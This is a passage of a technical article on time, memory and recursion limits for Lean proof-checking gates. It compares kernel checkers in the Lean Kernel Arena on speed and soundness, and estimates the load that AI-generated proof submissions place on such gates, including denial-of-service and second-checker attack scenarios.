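A program can also do a lot of work without allocating much memory. Lean's `addHeartbeats` function lets programmers add to the heartbeat count by hand when their code avoids allocation, but they have to remember to use it.

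Heartbeats are also a poor guide to memory use. Siddhartha Gadgil asked in the same discussion whether 10 KB per heartbeat was a reasonable estimate, so that a computer with 16 GB could allow a million heartbeats. De Moura replied that it depends on the program. One that keeps allocating and freeing small objects uses many heartbeats but little memory, while one that allocates a few large blocks uses few heartbeats but a lot of memory.

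Large integers belong to the second kind. Palalansoukî (2025), in *Weird memory leak in simp?*, reported a proof that made Lean take up more and more memory until the computer froze. The theorem states that the first entry of the vector (x, 1) is x, which is obvious whatever x is. The proof used `simp`, a tactic that rewrites a statement using known equations, with a single rule for reading the first entry. But x was this number:

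```lean
999999^(999999^(999999^999999))
```

The innermost power has about six million digits and takes up only about 2.5 MB. The next power is so large that its digit count itself has about six million digits, so no computer can store it.

Ullrich called this a runaway process and said the heartbeat and recursion limits should usually catch one, but apparently hadn't here, or not quickly enough. Nobody in the discussion traced the exact step responsible. Large-integer arithmetic would explain it, because a single huge multiplication adds almost nothing to the heartbeat count and Lean can't check the limit until the multiplication finishes.

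Palalansoukî also tried a taller tower of nines in place of x, and the kernel stopped with a deep recursion error. The theorem and the tactic were the same, so the number determined whether one of Lean's limits stopped the computation.

Other code can run past the limit because it rarely checks the heartbeat count. The tactic `linarith` proves inequalities between linear expressions, partly by using Gaussian elimination, a standard method for solving systems of linear equations. Eric Wieser told Aniva that it would be better if this algorithm didn't have to run in `CoreM`, the layer of Lean where tactics run. But `CoreM` is the only core layer with heartbeats. If a programmer writes the algorithm as an ordinary function outside `CoreM`, Lean can't check the limit until the function returns, which may take a long time for a large system of equations.

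Separate threads are another gap, since each thread has its own count. Yury Kudryashov reported in Morrison's discussion that a declaration timed out although Lean's measuring command gave a number below the limit. Miller suggested that the measurement could be unreliable if some of the work happened in another thread. Nobody confirmed this, and Kudryashov suspected an attribute that generates extra lemmas. If Miller was right, a limit that counts only one thread's work could also miss work done in another.

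### Timeouts that Lean could not catch

Reaching the heartbeat limit doesn't always produce an orderly error. In *How to set tactic timeout in Lean 4?*, Yang (2023) wanted to stop a single tactic after a certain time. Carneiro replied that Lean 4 had no equivalent of the Lean 3 command for this, and that exceeding the heartbeat limit caused a low-level failure that other code couldn't reliably catch.

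A week later, Macbeth (2023) reported in *timeouts* that Lean's server had crashed with an uncaught heartbeat exception during minor edits to a Mathlib file. Macbeth could reproduce the crash by reopening the file, but Morrison couldn't when following the same steps on another computer. Nobody found the cause, but the case shows that a timeout labelled "deterministic" can still lead to different outcomes on two machines. At a gate, a crash like this also hides why the check failed.

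Lean has since changed how programs catch these errors. *maxHeartbeats issue when migrating from v4.13.0 to v4.14.0* (Qian, 2024) describes a test of a proof search procedure on thousands of problems, each limited to 51,200 heartbeats. In version 4.13, Lean's ordinary error handling caught a timeout. In version 4.14 it no longer did, and a timeout stopped the whole test run. Böving pointed Qian to `tryCatchRuntimeEx`, a separate function for catching such errors, which solved the problem. An operator who checks many proofs in one Lean process needs this function too, or a single slow proof can end the batch.

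### Options in the submitted file

A submission can change its own heartbeat limit. While porting code from Lean 3, Dorais switched the limit off with one line:

```lean
set_option maxHeartbeats 0
```

An operator can set a different limit on the command line, but a `set_option` in the file overrides it. AXLE's callers can also raise the limit, and an example request in Axiom Math's *extract decls* sets it to 400,000.

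A submission can run its own code during elaboration, so banning the words `set_option` wouldn't stop it from raising its limit. Qian's test program set its limit from inside the running code, without a `set_option` line, and gave every problem a new allowance. A hostile submission could set a much larger limit the same way.

The setting can also fail for an honest user. Robert (2025), in *maxHeartbeats ignored in some cases?*, set a limit of 1 million on the command line and 1 billion in the file, but `simp` still stopped at 200,000. Jovan Gerbscheid asked whether Lean might be dividing the limit by five there. A fifth of 1 million is 200,000, but that would mean the setting in the file had no effect. The discussion ended without an explanation, so an operator who raises the limit for a slow proof should check the limit given in the error message.

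### Recursion depth and the stack

The option `maxRecDepth` limits how deeply calls can nest. For a long time it applied only to the elaborator, and the kernel stopped only when it ran short of stack. The depth at which the kernel stopped therefore depended on the platform, the Lean build and the compiler's optimisation level.

Since Lean 4.33.0, released on 10 August 2026, `maxRecDepth` also limits the kernel. The same file should now fail or succeed at the same depth on every machine. The failures that Silváši, Keizer and Mitra reported all came before this change, so a different computer might have accepted some of those proofs.

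The release notes warn that deeply recursive code may now need a higher `maxRecDepth`. A submission can raise this limit for its own compilation, but the replay function doesn't receive the submission's options. If replay uses the default depth, a valid proof could compile and then fail in the gate's replay. An operator can test for this the same way as for heartbeats.

A depth limit doesn't protect a gate from slow checks with little nesting, such as the comparison of t(40) with s(40) without a cache.

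Other kernels have their own stack limits. Nanoda gives each checking thread a 16 MiB stack, a size hard-coded in its source. Lean Kernel Arena raises this to 256 MiB because some of its tests nest too deeply for 16 MiB. An operator who adds an unmodified nanoda to Comparator gets the smaller stack, so nanoda may fail at the gate on proofs it handled in the Arena.

### Memory limits

Aniva (2025), in *Prevent memory exhaustion*, described tactics that used up all of a computer's memory and forced a reboot. Ullrich replied that Lean already had a memory option, `lean --memory`. Less than three months later, Gu (2025), in *How to set max memory in Lean?*, found that the option appeared in Lean's help text but produced an error about an unknown setting. Another user had the same problem with every version from 4.19 on, and nobody in the discussion offered a replacement. Operators should therefore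 test the option on their own version before relying on it.

Even if Lean's memory option worked, it might only end the process, which the operating system can already do. Aniva had suggested that Lean could refuse an allocation above the limit and return an error, but Wieser doubted that Lean code could recover from the refusal. Ullrich recommended cgroups, a Linux feature that limits the resources of a whole group of processes.

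The operator still has to choose a limit. The official kernel needs 9.9 GB to check all of Mathlib, and the small test file `magma-list-deep-n36` alone takes 7.8 GB. These are the limits that two AI-related tools document:

- AXLE's early endpoint for running Lean's Comparator has an example with 4,096 MB of memory and 120 seconds.
- LeanDojo's *Source code for lean_dojo.constants* sets a default of 32 GB of memory and one processor for running tactics. LeanDojo is a toolkit that connects AI provers to Lean.

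A limit of 4,096 MB would stop the official kernel on `magma-list-deep-n36`, even though it would finish well within the 120 seconds.

### Limits from outside Lean

Lean's heartbeat limit works only if the running code checks the count, and a submission can change or bypass that check. A gate therefore also needs a separate process to enforce a limit that the submission can't influence.

lean-bench's *Subprocess per measurement* gives the same reason for its design. lean-bench is a tool for timing Lean programs, and its documentation explains that Lean 4 has no portable way to interrupt arbitrary code from within. A program can ask a task to stop, but the task has to cooperate. The tool instead does the following:

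1. It starts each measurement in a new process.
2. A second task in the parent process checks every 25 milliseconds whether the measurement has finished.
3. If the time limit and a short grace period pass without a result, that task kills the measuring process.
4. The tool records that it killed the measurement, so nobody mistakes it for an ordinary failure.

If a measurement finishes just as the tool kills it, the tool records it as killed. This hardly matters for benchmarks. At a gate, it could turn an accepted proof into a timeout, but a proof that finishes so close to the limit would be unreliable anyway.

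Comparator starts other programs to compile and export the files, and these may keep running if the operator's script kills only Comparator. A cgroup solves this because it covers every process that Comparator starts. The command Lean recommends for running Comparator already uses `systemd-run`, a Linux program that puts what it starts into a cgroup. The documentation includes `systemd-run` to block a weakness in the sandbox, but the program's `MemoryMax` and `RuntimeMaxSec` settings can also limit memory and running time.

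Lean's own limits are still useful inside such a boundary because a heartbeat error shows which command ran over, whereas an outside limit can show only that a process ran for 10 minutes or used 16 GB. It helps to set the outside limits high enough that Lean normally stops first, so that they handle only the cases Lean misses.

### Four ways to measure a check

Elapsed time is the easiest measure to enforce from outside, but it varies with the computer and what else is running on it. *What Metric to Use When Benchmarking?* compares elapsed time with the number of instructions the processor executes. In one example, the confidence interval relative to the mean was about 10,000 times as wide for elapsed time as for instructions. A proof that takes close to the time limit can therefore pass on one run and fail on the next.

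The Lean Kernel Arena avoids this problem by counting instructions. It divides the count by 6 billion per second and calls the result virtual CPU time. The 33.7 minutes for checking Mathlib correspond to about 12 trillion instructions. A faster processor would finish sooner but get almost the same virtual CPU time.

Virtual CPU time doesn't measure how long someone has to wait. It doesn't reflect the time a checker saves by working in parallel, so nanoda, which uses four threads in the Arena, probably checks Mathlib in less than its virtual time of 16 minutes. It also counts every instruction equally, although one that has to fetch data from main memory may take much longer.

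Counting instructions also requires access to the processor's counters. James Hanson had to change a Linux security setting before the Lean Kernel Arena's tests would run on a local computer. According to lean-bench's *Platform notes*, the default setting on most versions of Linux is permissive enough for lean-bench's profiling, but macOS and Windows need different tools. A gate that runs submissions in a locked-down container may not have access to the counters. The Arena uses the count to compare checkers, whereas a gas limit, as in evmlean, stops a check at an exact point.

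Memory use can vary between similar tests. The official kernel took 32.1 milliseconds of virtual time on one 4 KB test and 32.3 on another, but used 102.4 MB for the first and 93.0 MB for the second. A difference of 9 MB hardly matters if the limit is 16 GB. The greater weakness of a memory limit is that a long computation can use little memory. The kernel spends 14.2 seconds on the test `loop-unfolded-once-bad` but uses only 103.6 MB, about as much as for a trivial file. For `gf3-matrix-product`, it needs 3.5 GB but only 1.82 seconds. A memory limit strict enough to stop `loop-unfolded-once-bad` would also stop nearly everything else.

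A submission can even use up time without doing any work, by calling a Lean function during elaboration that pauses the program for a chosen number of milliseconds. The pause involves hardly any allocations, runs few instructions and needs no extra memory, so elapsed time is the only one of the four measures that would reveal the delay.

| Measure | Repeatability | What it misses | Can a submission evade it? |
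|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbeats | Good with the same version of Lean and its libraries | Large integers, code that rarely checks the count, other threads, pauses | Yes, during compilation |
| Elapsed time | Poor, especially on a busy computer | Memory use | No, if another process enforces it |
| Instruction count | Very good on the same kind of processor | Memory use, waiting and pauses | Only by waiting, if another process counts every thread |
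| Memory | Good enough for a generous limit | Long computations that need little memory | Only by using time instead, if the operating system enforces it |

No single limit catches every case, but limits on elapsed time and memory together come closest when the operating system enforces them on the whole group of processes. They would have stopped Palalansoukî's runaway proof, the Arena's endless reductions and a submission that only pauses. They can't make the result repeatable, so an operator who wants others to be able to confirm a timeout should also record the heartbeat or instruction count and the versions of Lean and its libraries.

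## Whether slowness belongs to the proof or to the checker

The rejection view assumes that the proof causes the slowness. One way to test this is to run the same proof through different checkers. The assumption is reasonable if all of them are slow, but if only one is, the prover may have nothing to fix.

The Lean Kernel Arena can compare checkers on the same proofs because all 36 read the same exported files. No checker runs tactics or compiles source code, and virtual CPU time removes differences between machines. The times include starting the program and reading the file. The official kernel takes about 32 milliseconds to start, while nano-lean, a Rust checker, finishes some of the small tests in about 0.6 milliseconds, so a fifty-fold gap on a tiny file may come entirely from start-up.

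### Ordinary libraries and stress tests

The file in Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "mathlib"* has 112.1 million lines, and each checker has 68.7 minutes to process it. Nano-lean checks it in 63 seconds using 5.0 GB of memory, while the official kernel takes 33.7 minutes and uses 9.9 GB. Within the limit, 25 checkers accept Mathlib, 19 of them faster than the official kernel. Three others run out of time.

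Nano-lean's speed advantage is fairly steady on ordinary material. It is 13 to 41 times faster than the official kernel across the nine large library exports. If one library takes much longer than another in one checker, it generally does in the other checker too, so it makes some sense to say that a library contains a certain amount of work.

On the 46 performance tests, nano-lean's lead ranges from less than 2 times to more than 11,000 times. The table compares nano-lean with the official kernel, nanoda (the second kernel that Comparator supports) and rpylean, a checker written in a restricted form of Python.

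| Test | Official | nanoda | nano-lean | rpylean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathlib | 33.7 min | 16.0 min | 63 s | 96 s |
| proj-applied-struct | 14.0 s | 12.7 s | 1.2 ms | 1.7 ms |
| unfold-before-literal | 14.5 s | 12.8 s | 2.6 s | 1.4 ms |
| unfold-before-literal-fallback | 14.5 s | 12.6 s | 2.6 s | timeout |
| magma-string-pair-n9 | 8.2 s | 6.0 s | 0.5 s | crash |
| gf3-matrix-product | 1.8 s | 2.9 s | 0.8 s | 3.5 s |
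| let-fold | 63 ms | 1.9 s | 3 ms | 4 ms |
| eta-struct-major-no-whnf | timeout | timeout | accepts | timeout |

The test `gf3-matrix-product` comes closest to being slow whichever checker is used. No checker is more than 2.4 times as fast as the official kernel on it, but the fastest still takes only about 0.8 seconds. For each of the 46 tests, at least one checker gives the right answer in about 1.1 seconds or less, although the official kernel needs more than 10 seconds for nine of them. Statman's theorem implies that some proofs by computation are slow for every checker, but none of the Arena's performance tests is slow enough on every checker to be a problem for a gate for final results.

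### What the fast checkers do differently

Of the 28 checkers that accept the `proj-applied-struct` proof, 11 finish in 7 milliseconds or less, 13, including the official kernel, take between 10 seconds and a minute, and only four fall in between. This wide split suggests that one choice in the checker accounts for the difference.

Judging by the test's name, the choice concerns projections, which take one field out of a record. Suppose `slow n` takes a long time to compute and returns a pair, and a checker has to compare the first element of `slow 10` with the first element of `slow (9 + 1)`. It can compute both pairs and compare their first elements. Or, because both sides take the same element of the same function's result, it can compare `10` with `9 + 1`.

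The invalid variant `proj-applied-struct-arg-bad` supports this explanation. It is almost the same size, but presumably the arguments no longer match, so the shortcut fails and the checker has to do the long computation. Nano-lean takes 2.6 seconds on it, about 2,000 times as long as on the valid file. Kiota, a checker written from scratch in Rust, goes from 6 milliseconds to 2.64 seconds, according to Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "kiota"*. None of the 36 checkers is more than about six times as fast as the official kernel on the invalid file.

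Another large gap comes from how a checker represents variables. The fresh names that Lean's kernel gives to variables can make its cache miss repeated comparisons. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "nanobruijn"* describes a variant of nanoda that refers to a variable by its position instead, so the body of a function looks the same on every visit. In `fun x => fun y => x + y`, `y` is number 0, because its function is the nearest one, and `x` is number 1.

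The drawback is that these numbers change when an expression moves inside another function. Nanobruijn avoids copying the expression by storing a single offset beside it, such as "add 1 to every outside variable", and its cache can reuse results after adjusting the offset. Because the rest of the program comes from nanoda, comparing the two gives a fair idea of what the new design changes:

- On `app-lam`, the test with two identical functions at every level, nanoda takes 4.3 seconds and nanobruijn 32.5 milliseconds.
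- On `shift-cascade`, whose name suggests that it targets these offsets, nanoda takes about 6 milliseconds and nanobruijn 260.
- On `proj-applied-struct`, where variable names are not the problem, nanoda takes 12.7 seconds and nanobruijn 10.5.

The third difference determines whether a check ends at all. `eta-struct-major-no-whnf` is one of the two corner cases that seem to contain an endless reduction. Its name suggests a definition by cases on a record that the checker can never reduce to a visible outer layer. But if the type has only one form, that layer is fixed in advance, so the checker can write the record as "the record made of its own fields" and continue without reducing it. Nano-lean and the official kernel's November development version probably do this, since both accept the file. Version 4.35 of the official kernel probably tries to reduce the record first and never finishes.

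None of these differences explains nano-lean's steady lead on libraries. In a discussion of the Lean Kernel Arena, Chris Bailey, who wrote nanoda, attributed nanoda's lead on Mathlib mainly to simpler data structures and memory management, which are possible because it only has to check proofs, while the official kernel also has to serve the rest of Lean.

### Proofs that only the official kernel finishes quickly

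A checker that is faster on most files can still be much slower on a particular one. The files `unfold-before-literal` and `unfold-before-literal-fallback` differ by about 100 bytes, and the official kernel takes 14.5 seconds on each. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "rpylean"* shows that rpylean accepts the first in 1.44 milliseconds and times out on the second. Kefir, a Rust checker, takes about 3 milliseconds on each, so neither file is inherently hard.

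Eink0rn, a checker written in Haskell, is slightly faster than the official kernel on Mathlib and more than 2,000 times faster on `proj-applied-struct`. But it times out on `loop-unfolded-once`, which the official kernel accepts in half a second. Lazylean is also faster than the official kernel on `proj-applied-struct` but can't finish Mathlib.

If an operator replaced the official kernel with one of these checkers, the gate would stop timing out on some valid proofs and start timing out on others. Nano-lean is the best candidate on these results, because it answers all 46 performance tests correctly and never takes more than about 2.7 seconds. But developers can tune a checker to these public tests, so its slowest time in the suite is weak evidence of how long it would take on the slowest proof somebody could submit.

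A checker can also give a wrong answer quickly. Lean4Lean rejects the valid `proj-applied-struct` after 782 milliseconds and the two invalid variants after 782 and 781, according to Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "lean4lean"*. The nearly identical times suggest that it stops at the same point in all three files, perhaps at its limit on nested calls, before it reaches anything that distinguishes them. If so, the Arena is recording an unfinished check as a rejection. The same may be true of some of Lean4Lean's other six false rejections.

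### Whether speed costs soundness

A checker could be fast because it skips necessary work, in which case it might accept a false theorem. The Arena has 97 invalid proofs to catch such errors. Nine of the 36 checkers accept at least one of them:

| Checker | Invalid proofs accepted | Time on Mathlib |
|---|---|---|
| tenet-jvm | 1 | 21.0 min |
| nanoclo | 2 | 8.4 min |
| vow-lean-kernel | 2 | timeout |
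| canonical-min | 2 | rejects it |
| lazylean | 3 | timeout |
| rpylean | 4 | 96 s |
| metalean-slow | 4 | declines it |
| metalean-fast | 5 | rejects it |
| nanoclo-fortran | 6 | crash |

Six of the nine checkers that accept an invalid proof can't check Mathlib. The four fastest checkers on Mathlib (nano-lean, gruszka, mathgraph and sokonanoda) accept no invalid proof in the suite. So within the Arena, wrong acceptances are associated more with unfinished checkers than with fast ones.

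Rpylean is the only very fast checker that accepts files it should reject. The names of the four tests it fails, such as `const-level-arity` and `inductive-forged-all`, suggest that it omits some checks on universe levels and on the definitions of data types. Nano-lean rejects all four files and is still faster than Rpylean on Mathlib, so these checks can't take much time. Rpylean would probably still be fast if it included them.

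Other shortcuts do directly compromise soundness. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "proj-of-stuck-prop"* contains a proof of a contradiction that exploits a cache. The file builds three functions, A, B and C. As in the earlier `search` example, A and B compare as equal, and so do B and C, but a direct comparison of A with C fails. To save time, the affected kernels merged expressions they had found equal into one group and treated everything in that group as equal. After comparing A with B and B with C, they therefore treated A and C as equal.

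This lets a kernel treat the same type as a statement in one place and as data in another. The file uses that confusion to extract a Boolean value from a proof, which can make `true` equal to `false` because of proof irrelevance. No checker in the November round accepts the file, though someone had to find the problem first.

Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "proj-of-prop"* concerns a simpler shortcut, which is to use a record's declared type without checking the argument that went into the record. The test defines a record type whose only field is a proof of False, builds such a record from a proof of True, and takes out the field. A checker that takes the shortcut accepts the field as a proof of False. Checking the argument prevents this error but takes extra time, and is unnecessary when another part of the checker has already done it.

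Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "sonanoda"* describes a shortcut with a similar condition. When sonanoda compares two applications of the same function, it skips any arguments that are proofs and doesn't compare the statements they prove. This is safe if both applications are already known to be well typed, because the other arguments then determine those statements. In an earlier round, sonanoda rejected all 49 invalid proofs then in the suite. An error would come from using the shortcut where the condition doesn't hold, and 49 files can't cover every such place.

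### What a clean record is worth

The suite has since grown to 97 invalid proofs, which are not a random sample of possible attacks. Many target a specific mistake, often one already found in a real checker. The Arena ranks checkers first by wrong acceptances, so developers have a strong reason to fix those mistakes. A clean record therefore shows that a checker avoids the known errors, but it doesn't give the probability that the checker will reject the next invalid proof.

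A developer's own assurance is even weaker. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "vow-lean-kernel"* describes the checker as sound by construction on what it accepts, but the checker accepts two of the invalid proofs.

The definition of a wrong acceptance can also change. In August 2026, the Arena expected checkers to reject the files in Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "tutorial/116_etaRuleK"* and *Test "tutorial/117_etaCtor"*, because the official kernel rejected them. By late November, the Arena classified both as corner cases, where either answer was acceptable. Nano-lean accepts both files, so it would have had two wrong acceptances under the August rules. The official kernel's development version now also accepts the second file.

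Nano-lean accepts 11 corner cases that version 4.35 of the official kernel rejects. The kernel's development version accepts six of them, which suggests that Lean's developers consider at least those six harmless. None of the 11 is known to lead to a contradiction. But Joachim Breitner, who runs the Arena, wrote in February 2026 that it was unclear what external checkers should conform to, and whether that included every quirk of the official kernel. Until Lean's developers settle this, a gate that relies on nano-lean accepts slightly more proofs than one that relies on the official kernel.

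### Running a second checker after a timeout

The case for a second checker is that it can accept valid proofs that would otherwise time out, while adding very little computing time. If the official kernel reached a 10-second limit on `proj-applied-struct`, nano-lean could finish checking it in about a millisecond, and the prover wouldn't have to change anything.

Nanoda is the obvious second checker because Comparator already supports it, but it would rarely help. Nine performance tests take the official kernel more than 10 seconds. On eight of them, nanoda is between 38% faster and 6% slower. The ninth is an invalid proof, which nanoda rejects 61 times as fast. Nanoda also times out on both endless reductions. It is a separate program in another language, but it seems to follow many of the official kernel's rules for what to compute first. An operator who wants to rescue slow proofs needs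 a checker with different rules.

The drawback of accepting a proof from a second checker after the first times out is that users have to trust both checkers. An invalid proof then only has to get past one of the two kernels, whereas it has to get past both when Comparator runs nanoda as an extra check. If each kernel independently has a 1% chance of containing an error that an attacker can use, the chance that at least one has such an error is about 2%, while the chance that both do is 0.01%.

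It doesn't help much that timeouts are rare, because an attacker can cause one:

1. The attacker finds an invalid proof that the second checker accepts.
2. The attacker adds a valid lemma that is very slow in the official kernel, and makes the invalid proof depend on it.
3. The official kernel runs out of time on the lemma and never reaches the invalid proof.
4. The gate passes the submission to the second checker, which accepts it.

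If rpylean were the second checker, the attacker's first step would take no research, because the Arena publishes four files that rpylean wrongly accepts. With nano-lean, the attacker would have to find a new error.

An operator could reduce this risk by requiring two more checkers to agree, but some of the 36 checkers are not independent of each other. Nanobruijn and sonanoda both began as copies of nanoda. Lean4Lean derives from the official kernel and, according to Lean Kernel Arena, probably shares some of its errors. Nano-lean and gruszka give the same answer on all 30 corner cases. This may mean only that both follow Lean's theory closely, but the operator should check how the two programs are related before treating them as independent.

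The operator can also use a second checker without trusting it. If nano-lean accepts a proof that timed out, the operator can give the official kernel more time and still open the gate only when the official kernel accepts. An error in nano-lean would then waste computing time but couldn't let a false theorem through. This works for all the slow performance tests, since the official kernel finishes each in under a minute. More time won't help with a proof like `eta-struct-major-no-whnf`, so the operator has to trust another checker, wait for a new version of the official kernel, or ask for a different proof.

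As a second checker, Lean4Lean would reject `proj-applied-struct` in less than a second, and a gate that recorded this as the final result would mark a slow but valid proof as invalid. If the official kernel times out and only the second checker rejects the proof, the operator should find out why before telling the prover that the proof is wrong.

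## Whether generated proofs could exhaust a gate

An operator can easily allow extra time for one slow proof. The extra time becomes a serious burden if AI systems send the gate thousands of files a day and many of them are slow. Some valid proofs are slow because their argument needs a lot of computation. Others are slow by accident, because the program that found them wasn't designed to make them quick to check. Somebody could also write slow files on purpose to block the gate.

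### Honest proofs that need a lot of computation

In a football pool, players predict whether each match in a set will end in a home win, a draw or an away win. Eight matches have 6,561 possible sets of results. In 1989 a group of mathematicians published a set of 486 tickets that always includes at least one with seven or more correct predictions. Florath (2026) turned this and similar results into Lean proofs in *Formal Foundations and Proof-Carrying Certificates for q-ary Covering Codes in Lean 4*.

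The proof contains the 486 tickets and, for each of the 6,561 sets of results, a hint that leads to a suitable ticket. Lean only has to follow the hints. Even if it compares each suggested ticket with all 486, it makes about 3.2 million comparisons, which ordinary compiled code can do in well under a second.

Florath measured two ways of running such checks. In kernel mode, the kernel computes the answer by reducing terms. In native mode, Lean compiles the check to machine code and trusts the result.

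| File | Kernel mode | Native mode |
|---|---|---|
| SmallExplicitUpper | 99.5 min, 58.7 GiB | 24.0 s, 3.8 GiB |
| SmallLowerBounds | 103.1 s, 7.5 GiB | 57.1 s, 3.6 GiB |
| VanLaarhoven1989 (the 486 tickets and two smaller sets) | 77.1 min, 357 GiB | 37.7 s, 3.8 GiB |

All six runs finished on a server with 512 GiB of memory and a cap of 400 GiB. Native mode was up to 250 times faster, but it assumes that Lean's compiler is correct, so a gate that permits only Lean's three standard axioms rejects proofs that use it. The 486 tickets can pass such a gate only if they are checked in the slower kernel mode. Under AXLE's default limits of 120 seconds and 16 GB, only SmallLowerBounds would have a chance of finishing.

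The times are for whole files and include the extra run of the computation that `decide` makes in the elaborator, so they don't measure the replay alone.

Mian and Siddique (2026), in *A Kernel-Certified Verification of the Erdős–Mollin–Walsh Conjecture below 10^14*, describe a proof that needs far more time but much less memory. A number is powerful if every prime that divides it divides it at least twice. For example, 8 is 2 × 2 × 2 and 9 is 3 × 3, so 8 and 9 are two powerful numbers in a row. Nobody knows whether three can occur in a row. Mian and Siddique proved that this never happens below 10¹⁴:

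1. Suppose n, n + 1 and n + 2 are all powerful. If n were even, then either n or n + 2 would be twice an odd number, and 2 would divide it only once. So n is odd.
2. The kernel lists all odd powerful numbers below 10¹⁴ and picks out the pairs that differ by 2. There are seven, starting with 25 and 27.
3. In each pair, some prime divides the number in the middle only once. For 25 and 27 the middle number is 26, which is 2 × 13, so it isn't powerful.

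Listing the numbers takes nearly all the time. A single check up to 10⁸ took 12.6 seconds, but at 10⁹ the kernel ran short of memory and never finished. Mian and Siddique split the range up to 10¹⁴ into 3,204 intervals and checked each in its own process. The slowest interval took 61 seconds, and none needed more than 6.9 GB of memory. Together they used about 30 hours of processor time. An earlier proof up to 10¹², in 320 intervals, took another 16 hours.

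Much of that earlier work was avoidable. Measurements showed that the kernel retested the same numbers for square factors in every interval. After Mian and Siddique moved those tests into a shared table, the kernel could check the range up to 10¹² in 40 minutes instead of 16 hours. They could find and fix the cause because it was in their own algorithm, whereas Gross needed to know how Coq compares expressions. Asking the prover for a faster proof makes more sense in a case like Mian and Siddique's.

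Even after this improvement, the proof up to 10¹⁴ would take about 180 times as long as a limit of 600 seconds per submission allows. It would pass under a limit of 600 seconds per theorem, but that limit would let another submission with 3,204 theorems run for up to 534 hours. Comparator would also undo part of the split, because it replays the whole solution inside its own process.

The proof already needs too much computation for Mian and Siddique's own gate, a continuous integration service that rechecks the project after every change. The service checks the general lemmas each time but skips the interval checks, which exceed the free computing allowance. Readers have to rely on saved logs from an earlier build or repeat the 46 hours of checking themselves.

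A much more famous theorem takes less computation to check. In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-written solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid flow can break down after a smooth start. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), a group of about 10,000 AI agents found the proof after 88 hours, and writing and verifying it in Lean took 17 more hours. The published Lean project also covers a result about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, so the Arena's test `navier-stokes-euler` is almost certainly this project.

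The official kernel checks that file in 11.2 minutes with 2.5 GB of memory, according to Lean Kernel Arena. That is about 1% of the time it took to write and verify the Lean version. The file is 1.5 GB, which the kernel processes at about 2.2 MB per second, compared with 3 MB per second on Mathlib. The check takes 11 minutes mainly because the proof is long, and there is little sign of the slow comparisons that make short files slow to check. A gate that used the official kernel with a 600-second limit could have rejected the solution to one of the best-known problems in mathematics, while nano-lean checks the same file in about 16 seconds.

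Of the 36 checkers, 27 accept the file, six decline it, two time out, and one, Lean4Lean, wrongly rejects it after 76 seconds. According to Lean Kernel Arena, an AI agent wrote all of vow-lean-kernel, one of the two that time out. Declining a file can take almost as long as reaching a verdict. In Lean Kernel Arena's results, kiota runs for 7.3 minutes before it declines, while evmlean declines after 0.3 seconds. An operator planning how many processors to buy therefore has to include the time checkers spend on files they decline.

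### Proofs that are slow by accident

AI provers often use tactics that search for a proof and usually stop at the first one they find, however long the kernel will take to check it. Two valid files in the Lean Kernel Arena seem, from their names, to come from `grind`, a Lean tactic that combines several methods of automated reasoning. The official kernel checks the 9.9 MB file `grind-ring-5` in 2.2 seconds, which is quick for its size. It takes 25.8 seconds to check `grind-field-kernel-cancel`, which is only 2.3 MB. This is about 30 times as long as a file of that size would take at Mathlib's average speed.

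The Arena's collection doesn't show how often this happens, but Axiom Math's measurements of its own service give a better idea. AXLE ran out of time on 5 of 5,000 proofs (0.1%) with a 150-second limit. On a separate sample of 1,000 requests from real use, Comparator had not finished 62 (6.2%) after 600 seconds. The rates are hard to compare because the samples contain different proofs and Comparator does more work per proof. Neither is a general rate for AI-written proofs, but they give a plausible range for calculating a gate's load.

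An AI prover can also make a gate check the same slow lemma repeatedly. Suppose it submits a file 20 times, revising a different part each time, and one unchanged lemma always runs to a 600-second limit. The gate then spends 200 minutes on that lemma without reaching a verdict. A list of files that have already timed out stops exact repeats, but adding a comment or renaming a variable makes a file look new.

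### How a few timeouts use up a gate's capacity

Let h be the time an ordinary check takes, T the time limit and p the share of submissions that run to the limit. The average time per submission is

(1 − p) × h + p × T.

If 5% of submissions run to a 600-second limit and the rest take 10 seconds each, the average check takes 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 600 = 39.5 seconds. One processor can then handle about 91 submissions an hour, compared with 360 if none timed out. The submissions that time out take up 76% of its working time.

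| Share that time out | Average time, 600 s limit | Submissions per hour, 600 s limit | Submissions per hour, 60 s limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 s | 360 | 360 |
| 0.1% | 10.6 s | 340 | 358 |
| 1% | 15.9 s | 226 | 343 |
| 5% | 39.5 s | 91 | 288 |
| 6.2% | 46.6 s | 77 | 275 |
| 20% | 128 s | 28 | 180 |

Timeouts hardly matter at the 0.1% rate that AXLE measured, but at the 6.2% rate that Comparator reached, the gate needs almost five times as many processors. Lowering the limit to 60 seconds restores most of the capacity but also cuts off valid proofs that need between one and ten minutes.

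Waiting times deteriorate sooner than capacity does. Take a gate with one processor that receives an average of 60 submissions an hour at random times and checks them in order of arrival. Let λ be the arrival rate, here 1/60 per second, and S the time a check takes. A standard result in queueing theory, the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula, gives the average wait before a check starts:

λ × (average of S²) / (2 × (1 − λ × average of S)).

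- If every check takes 10 seconds, the average of S² is 100 and the average wait is 1 second.
- If 5% of checks take 600 seconds, the average of S² is 0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × 360,000 = 18,095. The average wait rises to 441 seconds, or more than seven minutes.

The gate in the second case is still idle a third of the time. Squaring S gives the long checks most of the weight, because every proof that arrives during a ten-minute check has to wait for it to end.

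A system as large as OpenAI's could produce a heavy load without any slow proofs. If 10,000 agents each submitted one file an hour, the gate would need 28 processors running constantly for ordinary 10-second checks, and 110 if 5% of the checks timed out. A large AI company could easily afford 110 processors to check its own proofs, but a small organisation running a public leaderboard might not be able to.

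Memory can run out before processor time. Florath's largest check uses as much memory as more than 20 checks at AXLE's default limit of 16 GB, so it can delay all of them by over an hour.

### Submissions meant to tie the gate up

An attacker can block a gate by submitting proofs that run until they time out, without getting a false theorem past it. With a 600-second limit, each submission occupies a processor for ten minutes, so 144 a day keep one processor busy and ten a minute keep 100 busy. A simple script can send ten a minute. In a competition with a deadline, a team could gain by delaying its rivals.

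Improving the checker cannot remove this possibility, because Statman's theorem rules out a checker that is fast on every input. A faster checker does make an attack harder, since it will reach the limit on fewer files.

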